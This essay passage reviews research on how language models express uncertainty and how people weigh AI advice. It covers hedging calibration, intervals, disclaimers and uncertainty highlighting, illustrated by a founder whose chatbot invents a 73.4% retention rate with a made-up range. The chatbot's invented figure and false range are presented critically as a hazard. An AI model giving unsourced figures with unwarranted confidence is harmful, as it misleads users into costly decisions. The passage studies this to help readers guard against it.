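Words such as "likely" have an advantage over numbers when nobody knows the precise probability, because a number would imply knowledge that doesn't exist. They have this advantage only if they match the evidence, and models often choose them badly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found calibration errors of up to 44% in the verbal expressions of five commercial models.

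Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to how consistent their answers were. They asked a model each question ten times, measured how often the other answers contradicted a given one, and added a hedge to match, such as "possible" when 40% to 55% of the answers agreed or "very likely" when 80% to 90% did. They then trained the model on the hedged answers.

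A score of 1 means that a model's wording matches its consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 on one set of questions before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training, it scored up to 0.78, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the style of hedge.

Some of the resulting sentences are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had, which expresses doubt but doesn't answer the question.

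The method also measures only whether a model's answers are consistent, so a model that keeps repeating an invented 73.4% would learn to label that figure "very likely".

### When a range makes a bad number more persuasive

A range gives the reader something to work with and admits uncertainty, but it can also increase the number's influence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) mostly found this effect in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 experiments with 17,615 people.

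In most of the experiments, people predicted the results of sports games and then saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. Others saw the same guess with an interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it included an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of them.

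Adding an interval to a prediction had a small effect. In the sports experiments, it made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction over their own. In an experiment on deaths from COVID-19, it raised the average weight people gave to advice from 0.48 to 0.52. The width of the interval made little difference. When people predicted other people's survey answers, they chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval.

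Most of the advice was good, so following it was sensible, but intervals also made random advice more persuasive. In one experiment, people chose an adviser's random baseball predictions 31.1% of the time without an interval and 35.4% with one. Another experiment, which compared good and random advice directly, found that people followed the good advice more often, by about 8 points, but found no sign that the interval's effect depended on the quality of the advice.

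Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use an interval to check their own estimate. Someone whose estimate falls outside it may conclude that the estimate is unreasonable and accept the adviser's instead. Suppose the founder starts with 40% and the chatbot replies, "73.4%, with a likely range of 71% to 76%". That range makes her 40% look impossible, although the chatbot has no evidence against it.

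An invented range can also do harm that a single number would not. The founder may treat 71% as the worst case and borrow money on the assumption that at least 710 of every 1,000 customers will stay. At the average rate for pet brands, only 440 would. The range has less effect on her estimate, which moves only 1.3 points further toward 73.4% if an interval raises the weight on advice by 0.04, as in the COVID-19 experiment.

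A range therefore needs evidence behind it too. The worked estimate's range of 35% to 65% has some evidence, because its ends come from calculations on published cancellation rates. Readers could also have reason to trust a model's ranges if its earlier ranges had been scored against the true values.

### Warnings under the answer

A warning leaves the figure in place and relies on the reader to treat it carefully. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. Participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, saw a figure attributed to ChatGPT with an explanation, and estimated again. The researchers set the figures themselves, at five levels from far too low to far too high, and showed good and bad advice equally often.

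One group saw ordinary advice. A second also saw a sentence telling them to verify the information because the model might not know their full context. A third saw words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. The fourth saw the steps of the calculation without the final number, which they could work out themselves.

Across all four groups, people moved at least slightly toward the advice in 79.7% of cases, more than halfway in 60.7%, and practically all the way in 32.7%. The disclaimer and the missing final number each significantly reduced the weight people gave the advice. The table shows how often people moved toward the advice at all, split by whether it was better than their own first estimate. It leaves out cases where the advice and the estimate were already close.

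| What people saw | Moved toward better advice | Moved toward equal or worse advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 91% | 85% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 91% | 78% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 93% | 77% |
| Calculation without the final number | 67% | 57% |

An ideal measure would lower only the use of bad advice (the second column). The disclaimer and the highlighting seem to do this, but both differences could be due to chance. Removing the final number clearly reduced the use of bad advice, but it reduced the use of good advice almost as much. It also roughly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate.

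None of the measures made the final estimates significantly more accurate. Across all groups, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% afterward. If people had always kept whichever figure was closer to the truth, the average error would have been 29.0%.

The disclaimer worked better on difficult logic questions from a law school admission test. People who saw it switched to correct advice 71% of the time and to wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 66% and 56% without it. This may be because readers can check a logical argument by following it but have little basis for checking a count of jellybeans in a photograph, though Bo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Readers also have little basis for checking an invented retention rate.

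The experiment's conditions also favored the disclaimer, because each person saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that appears constantly. If the same warning appears under every chatbot reply, the founder can't use it to tell that the 73.4% deserves more suspicion than the figure before it.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A more specific warning could show which parts of a reply are uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, some saw one for each step of the reasoning, and some saw each word shaded by its uncertainty. A comparison group saw only the answers. Everyone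 could open the links in an answer or search the web.

Showing percentages for each step reduced outside checking compared with showing no uncertainty information. The researchers estimated that people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and that web searches fell from 34% to 25%. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarized all the key information. The model itself produced the percentages, so they were a poor substitute for an independent source.

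Shading individual words, by contrast, raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although it was meant to show doubt. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so the effect on numerical estimates could differ. But the results are a reason to test any such display on people before assuming it makes them more careful.

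Readers may benefit more from being told what to check and how. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the claims most in need of checking, explains the concern and suggests what to do next. In a test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently with this tool than with simple confidence markers. The sample is small, but the approach suits a business plan with many figures. A note saying "No source for this retention rate; replace it with your own count after six months" gives the founder something to do, unlike a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

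### Writing down an estimate first

The founder can also protect herself by writing down her own estimate of the rate before she asks. *Bias by Necessity* describes an experiment in which seeing the evidence before the anchor reduced anchoring. A written estimate also lets her measure any later change in her view.

Making an estimate before seeing the AI's advice doesn't make people immune to it. Everyone in the jar experiment did this, and in almost a third of cases they still practically adopted the model's figure. Bo and colleagues argue that people rely on AI even more when its advice appears alongside the question, but their experiment had no group that saw it that way, so it can't show how much estimating first helps.

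The estimate is more useful if she also decides in advance how much weight an unsourced figure deserves. Suppose she writes down 40% and limits such figures to a tenth of the weight. The chatbot's 73.4% then moves her estimate to 43.3%, and she plans for 433 of every 1,000 sign-ups to remain customers. If she finds that the figure has no basis, she can ignore it and keep her 40%.
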